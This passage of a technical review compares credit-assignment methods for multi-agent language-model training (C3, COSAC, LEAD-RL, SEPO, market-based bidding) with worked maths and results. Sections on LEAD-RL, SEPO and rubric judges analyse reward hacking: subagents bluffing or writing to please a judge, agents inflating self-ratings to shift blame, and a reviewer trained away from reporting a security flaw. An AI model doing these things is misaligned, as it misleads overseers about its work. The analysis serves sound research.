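Training makes plan A more likely and plan D less likely. The same procedure works for any agent in a longer chain, and every later agent writes its message again. Because all the alternatives are real messages, C3 avoids the shift in credit that a blank message can cause.

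With so few continuations, luck still has a large effect. If σ² is the variance of a single result, n the number of alternatives and c the number of continuations of each, the variance of the error in a message's credit is:

σ² · n / (c · (n − 1))

For plans that succeed half the time, σ² is 0.25, so the typical error in this example is about 0.41, and Plan A's lead could easily be due to chance. With 16 continuations of each plan, the typical error would fall to 0.14.

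### When a rerun is exact

Chen and colleagues call C3's credit exact because, with enough continuations, it converges on the true difference between messages without relying on a model's predictions. For this to hold, the record must contain everything that affects later steps, or the rerun must redraw any missing random part with the same probabilities. Their maths teams meet this condition because each agent reads only the question, fixed instructions and earlier messages. Other teams would also have to record tool results, stored memories and decisions about who acts next.

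The condition fails when what happens next depends on something outside the record. For example, if a coding agent has edited files, restoring only the conversation leaves it with the wrong version of the program. *The Replay Gap* (Gonuguntla, 2026) addresses this problem by starting a fresh copy of the environment and repeating the recorded commands, which rebuilt the original state in 707 of 708 cases. But repeating commands can't unsend an email or return a live website to an earlier state.

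Reusing the recorded later steps instead of rerunning them would also give wrong results. When Gonuguntla handed a coding task to a different model 30% of the way through, only 3–8% of the original run's remaining actions matched the new run's.

Even a complete text record may not reproduce a model's exact internal state, because reprocessing the same text introduces small numerical differences. Matteson (2026), in *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, studied credit for single tokens at points where the model was nearly undecided. Repeating an exact replay changed 9–23% of the credit estimates, and feeding the text back in raised that share by 14–28 percentage points. Chen and colleagues describe this extra disturbance as close to zero on average, so for C3 it should mostly add noise that more continuations reduce.

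### Measured credit against predicted credit

COMA and similar methods train a critic to predict results instead of running the alternatives. Chen and colleagues compared this approach with C3 at points in the Reasoner–Actor team's work where there were four alternative plans. As a reference, they ranked the plans at each point using 16 new continuations per plan. C3, with its own four continuations per plan, had an average rank correlation of 0.69 with the reference (1 would mean the same order, and 0 no relationship). A critic trained on the same kind of data reached 0.29. Two separate references with 16 continuations per plan had a correlation of only 0.73 with each other, so C3 was close to the practical limit.

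The critic had the harder task because it judged each plan from its text alone, while C3 used four new results for each plan. The critic was also a small model, and a larger one might do better. But training the small critic on two or four times as much data did not close the gap with C3.

A firefighting simulation without language models gave similar results. In *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark*, Moghaddasi (2026) trained eight agents that controlled ground crews, bulldozers and aircraft. One version replayed each step without a given agent's firefighting action and credited the agent with the burning it had prevented. The burn score, a measure of how long the land burned, was 20.9% with this method, compared with 26.6% under a shared reward. In all eight paired runs, the method also beat a role reward that agents earned for treating land in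 or next to the fire. Credit from a COMA-style critic did no better than the shared reward.

The critics did well on the usual test of accuracy, explaining about 90% of the variation in the team's results, but their credit estimates for single actions were 9 to 42 times too large. A fire's random spread affects the result far more than one agent's action does, so a critic can predict the result well and still misestimate the action's effect.

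### The gain on MATH500

Chen and colleagues then used C3 to train the Reasoner–Actor team with a 4-billion-parameter model. They compared C3 with MAGRPO and with MAPPO, which uses a central critic. Over five training runs of each method, C3 averaged 82.8% on MATH500, MAGRPO 74.5% and MAPPO 69.3%. C3 led MAGRPO by 8.28 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 7.48 to 9.08. On the three other maths sets in this comparison, C3 and MAGRPO did not differ significantly.

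Most of the 8.28 points may come from learning to write shorter solutions. Each message in these runs had a limit of 512 tokens. In a second experiment with a limit of 2,048, the untrained team already scored 88.5% on MATH500, more than any team trained under the shorter limit. Training with C3 raised this to 89.5%. MAGRPO reached 89.0% before its training broke down and its score fell to 1.9%. C3 had a clearer lead on AMC23, scoring 81.1% compared with 78.3% for MAPPO and 75.8% for the untrained team. However, this experiment trained only one model per method, and AMC23 is a small set.

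C3's advantage may also come more from better credit for the Actor's answers than from better credit for the Reasoner's plans. For each problem, C3 used two plans with four answers to each, so it compared every answer with others that followed the same plan. MAGRPO made eight separate attempts and compared answers that followed different plans. AT-GRPO's results showed that grouping messages by their starting point can make a large difference, and Chen and colleagues don't report a run that separates this effect from that of the Reasoner's credit.

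C3 also needed fewer messages because it used the same eight answers to score the plans and to provide alternatives for the Actor. It needed ten messages per problem, while eight separate attempts needed 16. With the longer limit, C3 used 120 million training tokens and MAPPO used 192 million.

### Longer chains

With a fixed budget of alternatives, each point at which an agent writes a message gets fewer of them as the number of such points grows. If eight alternatives are split evenly, a team with two points gets four at each, and a team with four gets two. With five or more points, each gets fewer than two on average, which is too few to compare.

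Chen and colleagues therefore also tested longer teams with a larger budget of four alternatives at each point and four continuations of each. They split the continuations in half and checked whether the first agent's messages ranked in the same order in both halves. The table shows this agreement, the variance in the messages' true values and the variance due to chance.

| Team | Messages per attempt | Agreement between halves | Variance in true values | Variance due to chance |
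|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents | 2 | 0.64 | 0.077 | 0.023 |
| Three agents | 3 | 0.16 | 0.014 | 0.038 |
| Two agents, two turns each | 4 | 0.46 | 0.031 | 0.016 |
| Planner, two solvers, integrator | 4 | 0.28 | 0.025 | 0.033 |
| Five agents | 5 | 0.15 | 0.011 | 0.041 |
| Ten agents | 10 | 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.049 |

Chance variation roughly doubles from two agents to ten, but the differences between messages shrink about 25-fold. The first agent in the ten-agent chain only restates the problem, and its wording hardly affects the final answer. Two agents taking two turns each did better than three agents in a chain, so length alone doesn't explain the pattern. The third agent in that chain checks the answer, which may make the original plan matter less.

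More continuations could still reveal these small differences, but judging by the table, matching the two-agent team's agreement would take roughly 100 continuations in each half instead of two. Each continuation is also longer in a longer chain. With four alternatives for every message and four continuations of each alternative, C3 would require generating 24 messages for a chain of two agents and 760 for a chain of ten.

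### COSAC: estimating the result instead of scoring it

Deshmukh and colleagues at Adobe Research developed COSAC, which needs no scores beyond those of the original attempts. It has the same target as C3, the team's expected result after a message minus the expected result before the agent wrote it. This difference is a version of the aristocrat utility for agents that act in sequence.

The team makes a batch of attempts, and the verifier scores each one. COSAC sorts each agent's messages into categories, for example by the answer the agent chose. It then estimates how many points each category adds to the team's score, using ridge regression, a form of linear regression that keeps its estimates small when data are scarce. The later agents then write several simulated continuations of each recorded message. The fitted regression predicts the score of each continuation from the categories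 of its messages, so the verifier doesn't have to run again.

In the basic version, the predicted score is a sum with one term for each agent. The terms for earlier agents cancel, and the credit splits into two parts:

credit = direct effect + effect through later agents

Suppose a Planner writes short and detailed plans equally often. The regression gives a short plan 0.10 points and a detailed one none. It gives the Solver 0.70 points for a checked answer and 0.20 for an unchecked one. The Solver checks its answer 80% of the time after a short plan and 40% of the time after a detailed one.

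| | Short plan | Detailed plan |
|---|---|---|
| Points for the plan itself | 0.10 | 0 |
| Expected points from the Solver | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Direct effect (plan's points minus their average) | +0.05 | −0.05 |
| Effect through the Solver (its points minus their average) | +0.10 | −0.10 |
| Credit | +0.15 | −0.15 |

Two thirds of the short plan's credit comes from its effect on the Solver. In simulated games where each agent chose from four actions, leaving out this part of the credit clearly slowed learning when later agents closely followed earlier ones, but did no harm when they had no particular tendency to do so.

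COSAC requires less scoring than C3 but just as much text generation. With 12 attempts, four agents and four continuations for each agent, a training step involves 192 simulated continuations, all of which C3 would have to score. The saving is large if the score comes from an expensive judge model or a physical robot, but small for maths problems, where checking an answer takes very little computation.

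### Science questions and short programs

Deshmukh and colleagues first tested COSAC on ten multiple-choice science questions, using a team of four agents, each a model with 0.6 billion parameters. Each agent received the earlier agents' reasoning and answers before giving its own. If the most common answer was right, the team's reward was the share of agents that gave it. Otherwise, the reward was zero.

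Four agents answered a question about which of four materials would spread out to fill a larger container. The first and last agents correctly chose air, and the middle two chose water. MAGRPO gave all four an advantage of −0.016. COSAC gave the two right answers +0.040 and +0.138, and the two wrong ones −0.109 each.

After training, COSAC's average team reward was 0.910, compared with 0.838 for MAGRPO, 0.650 for C3 and 0.844 for HA-GRPO, which reweights attempts to account for updates to earlier agents. When the reward was the share of agents with the right answer, MAGRPO scored slightly higher than COSAC, 0.922 to 0.903. The differences between COSAC and MAGRPO are modest compared with the uncertainty from using only ten questions. Each team was also tested on the one question it trained on, so the results don't show whether it could answer new ones.

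The comparison puts C3 at a disadvantage. Deshmukh and colleagues gave each method a similar number of scores, which left C3 with two original attempts per step while the others had eight. Checking an answer against the answer key takes almost no computation, so giving each method equal computing time would have been more informative. They reserved about as much computing time for COSAC's runs as for C3's, and half as much for the other two methods.

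In the coding test, a planner, an implementer, a reviewer and a finaliser worked in sequence, each a separate model with 1.7 billion parameters. The team's reward was the share of unit tests that the final program passed. Over ten short tasks with three runs each, the average reward across all of training was 0.948 for COSAC and 0.867 for MAGRPO. COSAC's shortfall from a perfect score of 1 was therefore 61% smaller.

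One task, converting degrees to radians, accounts for 81% of that gain. COSAC won three of the other nine tasks, lost four and tied two. The two methods finished with the same reward in 22 of the 30 runs, so they differed mainly in how fast they learned.

COSAC also used a learning rate four times MAGRPO's, to make up for its smaller advantages. But AdamW, the optimiser in the science test, largely cancels differences in the scale of the advantages. If the coding runs also used AdamW, COSAC may have learned faster partly because it took larger steps.

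### Contributions that work only together

A regression that adds up one term per agent fails when a message is useful only in combination with another. Suppose two agents each write one part of a program, which works only if both parts use metric units or both use imperial units. If all four combinations are equally common, each agent succeeds half the time with either choice. The regression therefore gives both choices the same value, and neither agent gets any credit. But the second agent can see the first part, so it should get a credit of +0.5 for matching the units and −0.5 for failing to match them.

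Deshmukh and colleagues studied this problem with an XOR game, in which two agents each choose one of four numbers and the second sees the first's choice. The reward is 1 if the sum is even and −1 if it is odd, plus random noise. With one term per agent, the regression explained 18% of the variation in new rewards. Adding a term for every pair of choices raised this to 64%.

The pair terms also improved learning, as measured by regret, the reward a team loses by not playing perfectly. COSAC's regret was 0.144 with one term per agent, which was worse than MAGRPO's 0.104, and fell to 0.084 with the pair terms. In a version of the game where the agents' contributions added up, the pair terms raised COSAC's regret from 0.160 to 0.183. The designer therefore needs some idea of which contributions interact.

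The number of pair terms also grows quickly. The coding test used pair terms and had up to eight categories of text for each of its four agents, which gives up to 32 single terms and 384 pair terms. Each training run produced only 360 attempts. Terms for every combination of three agents would add up to 2,048 more. Sorting text into categories also loses information, because a sound plan and a similar one with a fatal mistake can end up in the same category. C3 avoids both problems by running the actual messages.

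### What better credit can change

C3 is designed to give the same average update as a team reward, and COSAC should match it to the extent that its regression is accurate. Both can improve on a team reward by making the updates less noisy. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (Ben-Gal and Tong, 2026) tested how much reducing noise helps. In its teams, several agents each answered a maths problem and a router picked one answer to score. With three agents, credit for each agent's contribution did no better than a shared reward. With nine, it did better in 24 of 30 comparisons and worked at twice the learning rate. But the nine agents didn't read each other's work, so the result may not apply to a chain.

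Their measurements also show that poorly estimated credit can be worse than none. When the router had learned which answers to pick, exact credit would have had a quarter to half the noise of the shared reward. The estimated credit had about twice as much noise as the shared reward early in training and 15 times as much later.

Less noise should make credit for faulty work more accurate. For example, a true summary might lead to the right answer 80% of the time and a false one 50%. A team reward can reinforce the false summary after a single lucky attempt, but C3 would usually rank it below the true one after enough continuations. But if a later agent always corrects the error, both summaries lead to the same result and C3 gives them equal credit.

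C3 may not revive an idle agent either, because a useful message that the agent never writes can't earn credit.

Like other forms of counterfactual credit, neither method can teach a goal that the team's score leaves out. Suppose a reviewer reports a security flaw that the unit tests don't cover, and this lowers the program's chance of passing them all from 95% to 90% because the repair sometimes breaks something else. With four continuations of each review, the estimate of that five-point drop has a typical error of about 19 points, so C3 would often fail to detect the drop. With a thousand continuations of each, the error would be about one point, and C3 would consistently train the reviewer not to report the flaw.

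## LEAD-RL: a judge decides which subagents share in the result

Measuring credit by rerunning the team takes a lot of compute when a single answer requires hundreds of steps of web research. LEAD-RL, which researchers at Ant Group and their co-authors introduced in November 2026, instead uses a separate language model as a judge. The judge reads each subagent's report and decides whether that subagent shares in the team's success or failure.

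*From Delegation to Coordination* describes a main agent that sends written briefs to as many as 16 subagents, which search the web in parallel. Each subagent returns a report, and the main agent combines the reports into an answer. One model plays every role, so the agents share weights, but each has its own context. The design follows *SearchSwarm* (Lan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), in which the main agent has to explain in each brief why the subtask matters, what information it already has and what it has ruled out. Subagents have to cite a source in their reports for every important conclusion.

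In one example, the team had to identify a cricket match from the 1980s from several clues and add up its extras, the runs not credited to any batter. The main agent picked five candidate matches and gave each to a different subagent, with the same checklist. Four subagents ruled out their matches. The fifth match fitted, and the main agent rechecked its scorecard before answering 34. The answer might well have been the same with one of the four negative reports hidden. SHARP would then give no credit to the subagent that wrote that report, but a judge can still recognise the report as useful.

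### Three labels and six cases

The judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro, receives the question, the right answer, the brief, the report and excerpts from what the subagent's tools returned. It doesn't see the team's final answer or whether that answer was right.

The judge labels a report helpful if it gives accurate, supported information that helps reach or confirm the right answer, or correctly rules out a plausible wrong one. A report is harmful if it confidently makes a misleading claim that leads away from the right answer. Everything else is neutral, including a cautious account of a failed search and a right answer stated without evidence.

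The training program then filters the team's advantage so that helpful reports can't receive a negative advantage and harmful ones can't receive a positive one. The table shows a subagent's advantage when two of four attempts at a question succeed, which makes the team's advantage +1 or −1.

| Judge's label | Team succeeds | Team fails |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | +1 | 0 |
| Neutral | +1 | −1 |
| Harmful | 0 | −1 |

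The main agent always receives the team's advantage, whatever the labels.

The judge also gives each label a confidence score. If the score is below 0.8, the program changes a helpful or harmful label to neutral, so the subagent gets the ordinary team reward. Subagents that reach a model-side limit before finishing a report also count as neutral.

The subagents in an attempt share a total weight in the update, which starts at 0.4 relative to the main agent and falls to 0.2 during training. The program divides this weight equally among the subagents that still have a nonzero advantage after filtering. Launching more subagents therefore doesn't increase their total influence, but protecting some of them increases the weight on the rest. Suppose an attempt with five subagents fails early in training, when the total weight is 0.4. If all five reports are neutral, each subagent has a weight of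 0.08. If the judge calls four of the reports helpful, the fifth subagent has the whole 0.4.

### Main-only, shared and filtered credit

The main experiment compared four versions of a team built on Ling-3-Flash, a model with 124 billion parameters. The first version had learned only by imitating recorded examples of delegation. The other three started from that version and were trained further with reinforcement learning on the same data. One trained only the main agent, as Moonshot did with Kimi K2.5, one trained every agent on the team reward, and one used LEAD-RL's filter. The table gives their results on BrowseComp. The speed-up is an idealised estimate of the benefit of working in parallel.

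| Training | Accuracy | Helpful reports | Harmful reports | Critical-path steps per question | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised start | 72.50% | 27.11% | 12.89% | 403 | 1.35× |
| Main agent only | 70.39% | 27.42% | 11.21% | 422 | 1.42× |
| Everyone, team reward | 71.00% | 21.15% | 13.84% | 323 | 1.39× |
| Everyone, LEAD-RL | 73.49% | 31.52% | 9.87% | 244 | 1.71× |

LEAD-RL beat the team reward by 2.49 points and shortened the critical path by 24.5%, although its reward doesn't penalize time. But it beat the supervised model it started from by only one point. More than half of its lead over the team reward arose because training with the team reward made that model worse. The original Ling-3-Flash scored 58.0% with the same tools and subagents, so imitation accounts for nearly all of the total improvement.

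The accuracy figures have no error ranges. On a thousand questions, the typical error in the difference between two scores would be about two points, or somewhat less if both teams answered the same questions. The LEAD-RL run was also longer, with 60 recorded updates compared with 34 and 35 for the other two. Each run's checkpoint was chosen using the same validation set, but LEAD-RL had more checkpoints available.

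The evidence for the shorter critical path is stronger, because it also appears at equal training length. After 30 updates, the team trained with the team reward answered 55.1% of its training questions correctly and needed 226 critical steps per question, while the team trained with LEAD-RL answered 55.2% correctly and needed 132. This advantage may not last, because after about 50 updates LEAD-RL's path also began to lengthen faster, without a lasting gain in accuracy. *From Delegation to Coordination* hypothesizes that better reports save the main agent from searching again.

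The report labels give a rare direct measurement of how a team reward affects intermediate work. Under the team reward, the share of helpful reports fell by six points from the supervised start, and the share of harmful ones rose by one. A judge assigned these labels too, so LEAD-RL's better figures partly show that its subagents learned to produce what such a judge approves of. The labels had no effect on training in the team-reward run, so this doesn't apply there. Its subagents may have become less careful, or its main agent may have sent several of them after the same fact, which would lower the helpful share because the judge labels duplicated work neutral.

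Other researchers have trained subagents successfully on a shared score. *WIDESEEK-R1* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave every agent the same advantage because the researchers feared that more complex credit rules would lead to reward hacking. Training raised the 4-billion-parameter team's score on WideSearch from 31.2% to 40.0%. Using the trained model only for the subagents helped about as much as using it only for the main agent, so the subagents had improved too. The WIDESEEK-R1 model started from a much lower level than the one in the LEAD-RL comparison, which left more room for a crude signal to help.

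### Why the filter is not a baseline

In *Multi-Agent Deep Research*, Hong, Yin and colleagues (2025) describe an earlier Ant Group system in which a subagent's reward was 50% judge's grade, 40% team result and 10% valid format. They warn that putting too much weight on the grade lets subagents pursue things that don't help the team. Training both roles this way worked better than freezing the subagents, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the grade from that of joint training.

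LEAD-RL has no such weight, but its labels can change the average update. *From Delegation to Coordination* describes the labels as only directing the team's result to the right agents, and they do leave the team's score unchanged. However, as the earlier worked example showed, a baseline leaves the average update unchanged only if it doesn't depend on what the agent wrote. The filter subtracts the whole advantage from some reports and nothing from others, depending on what the report contains.

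Let m be the team's average success rate on a question, and s its success rate after a particular kind of report. In a large group of attempts, and before dividing by the standard deviation, that report's average advantage is:

neutral: s − m

helpful: s · (1 − m)

harmful: −(1 − s) · m

A neutral report gets the same average as under a team reward. A helpful report's average is never negative, however badly the team does after it, and a harmful report's average is never positive. The table shows two invented cases. In each, the subagent writes two kinds of report equally often, and the team succeeds 60% of the time overall.

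| Case | Report | Success rate | Label | Team reward | LEAD-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge is right | Accurate | 70% | Helpful | +0.10 | +0.28 |
| | Misleading | 50% | Harmful | −0.10 | −0.30 |
| Judge is wrong | Plain | 70% | Neutral | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| | Polished | 50% | Helpful | −0.10 | +0.20 |

When the judge is right, the gap between the two reports grows from 0.20 to 0.58, so the subagent should learn to be accurate more quickly. When the judge overrates the polished report, training makes that report more common even though the team does worse after it, so the filter fails Wolpert and Tumer's condition.

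The filter can also reinforce behaviour that the team's score doesn't reward. If the main agent always corrects misleading reports, so that the team succeeds 60% of the time whether a report is accurate or misleading, a team reward and C3 favour neither kind on average, whereas LEAD-RL gives the accurate report +0.24 and the misleading one −0.24.

Changing who shares in a reward has a similar effect in teams where a router picks one agent's answer. Ben-Gal and Tong prove that rewarding only the chosen agent trains it to increase its own expected reward from being chosen, which can differ from the team's expected reward. If two agents both have the right answer and the router picks the first 80% of the time, the first earns 0.8 on average, although the team would do equally well without it.

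LEAD-RL's filter can remove an advantage but cannot create one, so the judge's labels have no effect when all four attempts succeed or all four fail. Dr. MAMR's influence bonus, by contrast, matters most in those cases. Even among reports that the judge calls helpful, LEAD-RL favours those after which the team succeeds more often.

### Reports written for the judge

A subagent whose reports always earn the helpful label shares in every success and takes no direct blame for any failure. It could therefore learn to write for the judge instead of for the main agent that has to use the report. The judge assesses a report's potential usefulness, not whether the main agent understood it, so a report that buries the decisive fact under well-sourced detail could still be labeled helpful.

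A subagent that finds nothing might also gain by bluffing. Suppose its report doesn't affect the team's success rate. An honest account of the failed search is neutral, with an average advantage of zero. If the subagent makes a confident claim instead, it gains as much from a helpful label as it loses from a harmful one, so bluffing helps it if it fools the judge more often than it gets caught. The rubric discourages this by requiring evidence for a helpful label and counting a weak inference as harmful when it is presented as fact. The judge also reads the tool results directly, which makes invented evidence easier to catch.

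The rule permits these behaviors, but *From Delegation to Coordination* doesn't report that subagents did any of them. Accuracy rose alongside helpful reports, which is some evidence that subagents weren't severely exploiting the judge.

Models do learn to exploit judges in other settings. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models to satisfy checklists that a judge applied. They measured the share of newly gained checklist credit that three stronger models all rejected. With a weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions. With a better judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. Even then, though, models judging overall quality without the checklist preferred answers from before training. After training, answers were more complete but less factually accurate and less relevant.

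Such habits can take time to appear. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave their judges a bias, for example towards answers that contained self-praise. The trained model learned to exploit the bias in six of eight settings, starting between step 68 and step 478. Exploitation tended to start sooner when the favoured habit was already more common in good answers. LEAD-RL's 60 updates may therefore have been too few to reveal a similar problem, although step counts from such different set-ups are only a rough guide. In both studies the judge's score was part or all of the reward, so the pressure to raise it was probably stronger than in LEAD-RL.

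LEAD-RL depends heavily on how good its judge is, but *From Delegation to Coordination* reports no comparison of the judge's labels with human ones. In *EG-GRPO* (2026), which also uses a judge to assess web research, the judge agreed with people 91% of the time, across 67 claims, about whether the retrieved text supported the claim. LEAD-RL's judge has a harder task because it also has to decide whether a supported claim advances the search.

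The LEAD-RL experiments also don't vary the judge, the confidence threshold or the subagents' weight. A useful control would block the same number of advantages at random. If that worked equally well, the benefit would come from smaller or less frequent updates to the subagents rather than from the labels. Researchers could also hide either the helpful or the neutral reports from the trained main agent and compare how much its accuracy falls.

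### Who takes the blame

The main agent is penalised whenever the team fails. As with Kimi K2.5's orchestrator, training can penalise a good brief because a subagent wrote a bad report, and here the subagent avoids the penalty if the judge rates that report helpful. The main agent might learn to check reports more carefully, which would help, or to delegate less. In the run that trained only the main agent, so that it alone was penalised for failures, the critical path became slightly longer than at the supervised starting point. Extra checking might explain this, but other explanations are possible.

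Honest subagents can also receive a larger share of the penalty. A subagent that reports a failed search gets a neutral label, so it receives the full negative advantage when the team fails. If the judge protects its colleagues, the division rule also increases its weight, as in the example with five subagents. The same rule gives it more credit when the team succeeds and its colleagues' reports are harmful.

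The protection is incomplete because the agents share weights, so penalties on the main agent's text affect the subagents too. With separate weights, the team's failures would have less effect on a subagent that the judge rated well.

### Dependence on the answer key

LEAD-RL uses the answer key twice, once for the team reward and once for the judge. If the key is wrong, the judge may also label accurate reports harmful because they lead away from the key's answer. For a subagent like SHARP's worker in the Virginia example, the filter could then remove the credit in every successful attempt and leave the blame in every failed one.

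Needing an answer key also limits where the method can work, because many research tasks ask for a judgment or a survey of the evidence and have no single right answer. For those tasks, a judge would have to decide what is misleading without knowing the answer, and the LEAD-RL experiments don't test whether it could. After training, the team needs neither the key nor the judge.

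## SEPO and bidding agents: credit that the agents themselves influence

LEAD-RL's judge is a separate model that gains nothing from its verdicts. In two other methods from 2026, the agents help decide how much credit they get. SEPO's agents rate themselves and each other, while the agents in a bidding swarm offer part of their credit for the right to act.

### How SEPO turns ratings into rewards

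Li and colleagues tested SEPO on the same Thinker and Solver team as CCPO. A verifier scores the answer +1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong. Each agent also rates itself and its partner on a fixed scale. An agent's score is a weighted average of its own rating of itself and its partner's rating of it. Its share is its score divided by the sum of both agents' scores. The reward is then:

right answer: 1 + 0.2 · (share − average share)

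wrong answer: −1 − 0.2 · (share − average share)

The average covers all attempts at the same problem. An agent with a larger share gets more credit for a right answer and more blame for a wrong one. The ratings move the reward by at most 0.2, so they can't make a failure score as a success. They also take little compute, since SEPO doesn't need the extra solo attempts that CCPO does.

### When a larger share pays

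Suppose an agent raises its share by d without changing p, the team's chance of success. It gains 0.2d when the answer is right and loses 0.2d when it is wrong, so its average gain is:

0.2d · p − 0.2d · (1 − p) = 0.2d · (2p − 1)

An agent therefore benefits from a larger share whenever the team succeeds more than half the time. In an invented example, ratings run from 0 to 1, and self-ratings and partner ratings count equally. If every rating is 0.6, each agent has a share of 0.50. If the Thinker instead gives itself 1.0 and the Solver 0.2, the Thinker's share rises to 0.67.

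| Thinker's ratings | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average at p = 0.8 | Average at p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal, share 0.50 | +1 | −1 | +0.600 | −0.400 |
| Inflated, share 0.67 | +1.033 | −1.033 | +0.620 | −0.413 |

On problems the team usually solves, the Thinker gains by overrating itself and underrating its partner. On problems the team usually fails, it gains by doing the opposite, which shifts the blame. Neither incentive depends on what the Thinker contributed. Excluding self-ratings wouldn't solve this, because an agent could still increase its share by underrating its partner. If the Solver distorts its ratings in the same way, both shares return to 0.50 and the ratings no longer indicate who helped.

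This incentive acts directly on the ratings only if the agents are trained on the text that contains them, which Li and colleagues don't specify. If they aren't, they can still learn to write plans and answers that earn high ratings. The small weight limits the damage. At a success rate of 80%, a plan that raised the Thinker's share by 0.2 would earn more reward even if it lowered success to 79%, but not if it lowered it to 78%.

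That limit may not hold once the algorithm divides by the standard deviation, as GRPO and GSPO normally do. A team that succeeds 80% of the time gets all four attempts at a problem right 41% of the time, and under a team reward it learns nothing from those problems. Under SEPO, if the Thinker's share is 0.67 in one attempt and 0.50 in the others, the rewards differ by 0.033, but dividing by the standard deviation gives the attempt with the inflated share an advantage of +1.73, as much as a single right answer among four would get. When all four attempts fail, the attempt with the smallest share gets the largest advantage.

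Group centring, an optional step that subtracts the average share, prevents an agent from earning a bonus by claiming the same large share in every attempt. It doesn't remove the incentive to claim a larger share, because an attempt with a larger share than the others still earns a bonus when the team succeeds.

### SEPO against the team reward

Li and colleagues compared SEPO with a team reward under GSPO. The table shows accuracy with the team reward before the arrow and with SEPO after it.

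| Model | MATH500 | AMC23 | Gaokao 2023 | Minerva Math | AIME25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 57.8 → 59.2 | 42.5 → 35.0 | 46.2 → 46.5 | 16.2 → 16.9 | 6.7 → 6.7 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 87.0 → 87.0 | 82.5 → 85.0 | 73.3 → 73.3 | 27.9 → 26.5 | 30.0 → 30.0 |

SEPO scored higher in four comparisons, lower in two and the same in four. Its clearest gain, on MATH500 with the smaller model, was seven problems out of 500, and its largest loss was three problems out of 40. Each figure comes from a single training run, so there is little evidence that the ratings helped or hurt.

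Li and colleagues warn that such ratings can be "noisy or exploitable", but they don't report how the ratings changed during training, so it is unknown whether the agents learned to inflate them. Plotting each agent's self-rating against its partner's rating of it, separately for easy and hard problems, would show whether they did.

### Paying for the right to act

An agent can inflate a rating without losing anything, but it can be made to pay for a high bid. In the 1980s, the computer scientist John Holland used bids to assign credit in systems of simple rules. *Market-Based Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Worlds* (Kwee, Hutter and Schmidhuber, 2001) describes his method, the bucket brigade. Rules whose conditions match the current situation make bids, and the highest bidders act. They pay their bids to the rules that acted just before them and set up the situation. A rule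 that pays 5 to act and then receives 8 from its successor gains 3, even if it gets no reward from the environment. Over many attempts, credit for a final success can pass back along the chain. Rules that run out of money are replaced.

Holland's system could create money from nothing, and some rules could profit from actions that didn't help the system as a whole. Eric Baum's Hayek machine, from the 1990s, tried to close these loopholes with strict property rights. The agent that acts owns the world until it sells ownership to the next bidder, and it grows richer only if it earns more than it paid. *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* (2020) recounts Baum's observation that the best bid equals the value of acting. *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (2025) describes a later version that used Vickrey auctions, in which the winner pays the second-highest bid. This version has an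 equilibrium in which the agents' bids produce the best policy for the whole system.

Reaching such an equilibrium is harder than proving that it exists. Kwee and colleagues rebuilt a Hayek machine and found it difficult to keep stable. Five hand-written agents could stack blocks to a height of 30, but when the system had to find its own agents, it typically stalled at five. Adding new agents to the five hand-written ones slowed progress, probably because the new agents always outbid them.

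*Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to language models without changing any weights. Its agents are different prompts for one frozen model, each with a fixed bid. Agents that go bankrupt are removed, and rich ones produce variants. A new agent's bid is set just above its rivals' so that it gets at least one chance to act. On a set of maths problems, accuracy rose from 15.9% to 57.0% in the best run, but the average over runs was 43.9%. A single unrestricted agent reached 51.9%.

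### A swarm that learns to bid

In *Learning Self-Orchestration in Decentralized Agent Swarms*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained both the bids and the actions, using a method they call market-based post-training (MPT). (They are not the Xu and colleagues behind WIDESEEK-R1 or *Learning What to Skip*.) In the main experiment, three agents with separate weights share control of one Minecraft character and try to make an iron pickaxe. The Logger gathers wood, the Miner digs and the Smith crafts. At every turn, each agent bids 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8, and the highest bidder acts.

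The bid is the fraction of its value that the winner passes back to the agent that acted before it:

value = reward this turn + next winner's bid · next winner's value

credit = (1 − own bid) · value

The table shows three turns with invented bids and the game's actual rewards for a log, a piece of cobblestone and a stone pickaxe. The calculation starts with the Smith and works backwards.

| Turn | Bid | Reward | Received from next agent | Value | Passed back | Kept as credit |
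|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Logger chops a log | 0.2 | 1 | 8 | 9 | 1.8 | 7.2 |
| 2. Miner digs cobblestone | 0.4 | 4 | 16 | 20 | 8 | 12 |
| 3. Smith crafts the pickaxe | 0.8 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 16 | 4 |

The Logger has no predecessor, so its 1.8 is discarded. The baseline for each agent's actions is that agent's own average credit.

An MPT bid carries less risk than one in Baum's system, because an agent pays nothing if it earns nothing. If the credit also trained the bids, an agent could gain by winning a turn that would earn the team more if another agent took it. Suppose the team would earn 10 more points if the Miner acted next and 20 more if the Smith did. If the Miner won with a bid of 0.8, it would keep 2 points of credit. If it lost, it would earn nothing for that turn.

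MPT avoids this by training bids on the team's result. When at least two agents bid for a turn, the program returns to that point and samples new bids from the winner until one is low enough for the runner-up to act. It plays both versions to the end, adds up the team's rewards from that turn onwards, and makes the bid from the better version more likely. This is counterfactual credit for the decision to act. It requires restoring the exact state, as C3 does, and each version is played only once, so luck can decide which bid is reinforced.

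The comparison adjusts only the winner's bid. An agent that always bids zero never acts, so neither its actions nor its bids receive direct training. An agent whose only job was to warn the user would also tend to lose its turns, because its warnings would take time and earn no points.

### Did bidding help?

Xu and colleagues compared MPT with a single agent trained with the same amount of computation. On new Minecraft worlds, MPT earned an average of 41.5 points out of a possible 140, and the single agent earned 20.3. MPT also did better at robot navigation (1.23 against 0.52) and at web research (21.0% of answers right against 9.0%). MPT's three agents have three times as many weights in total, which gives it an advantage in the comparison.

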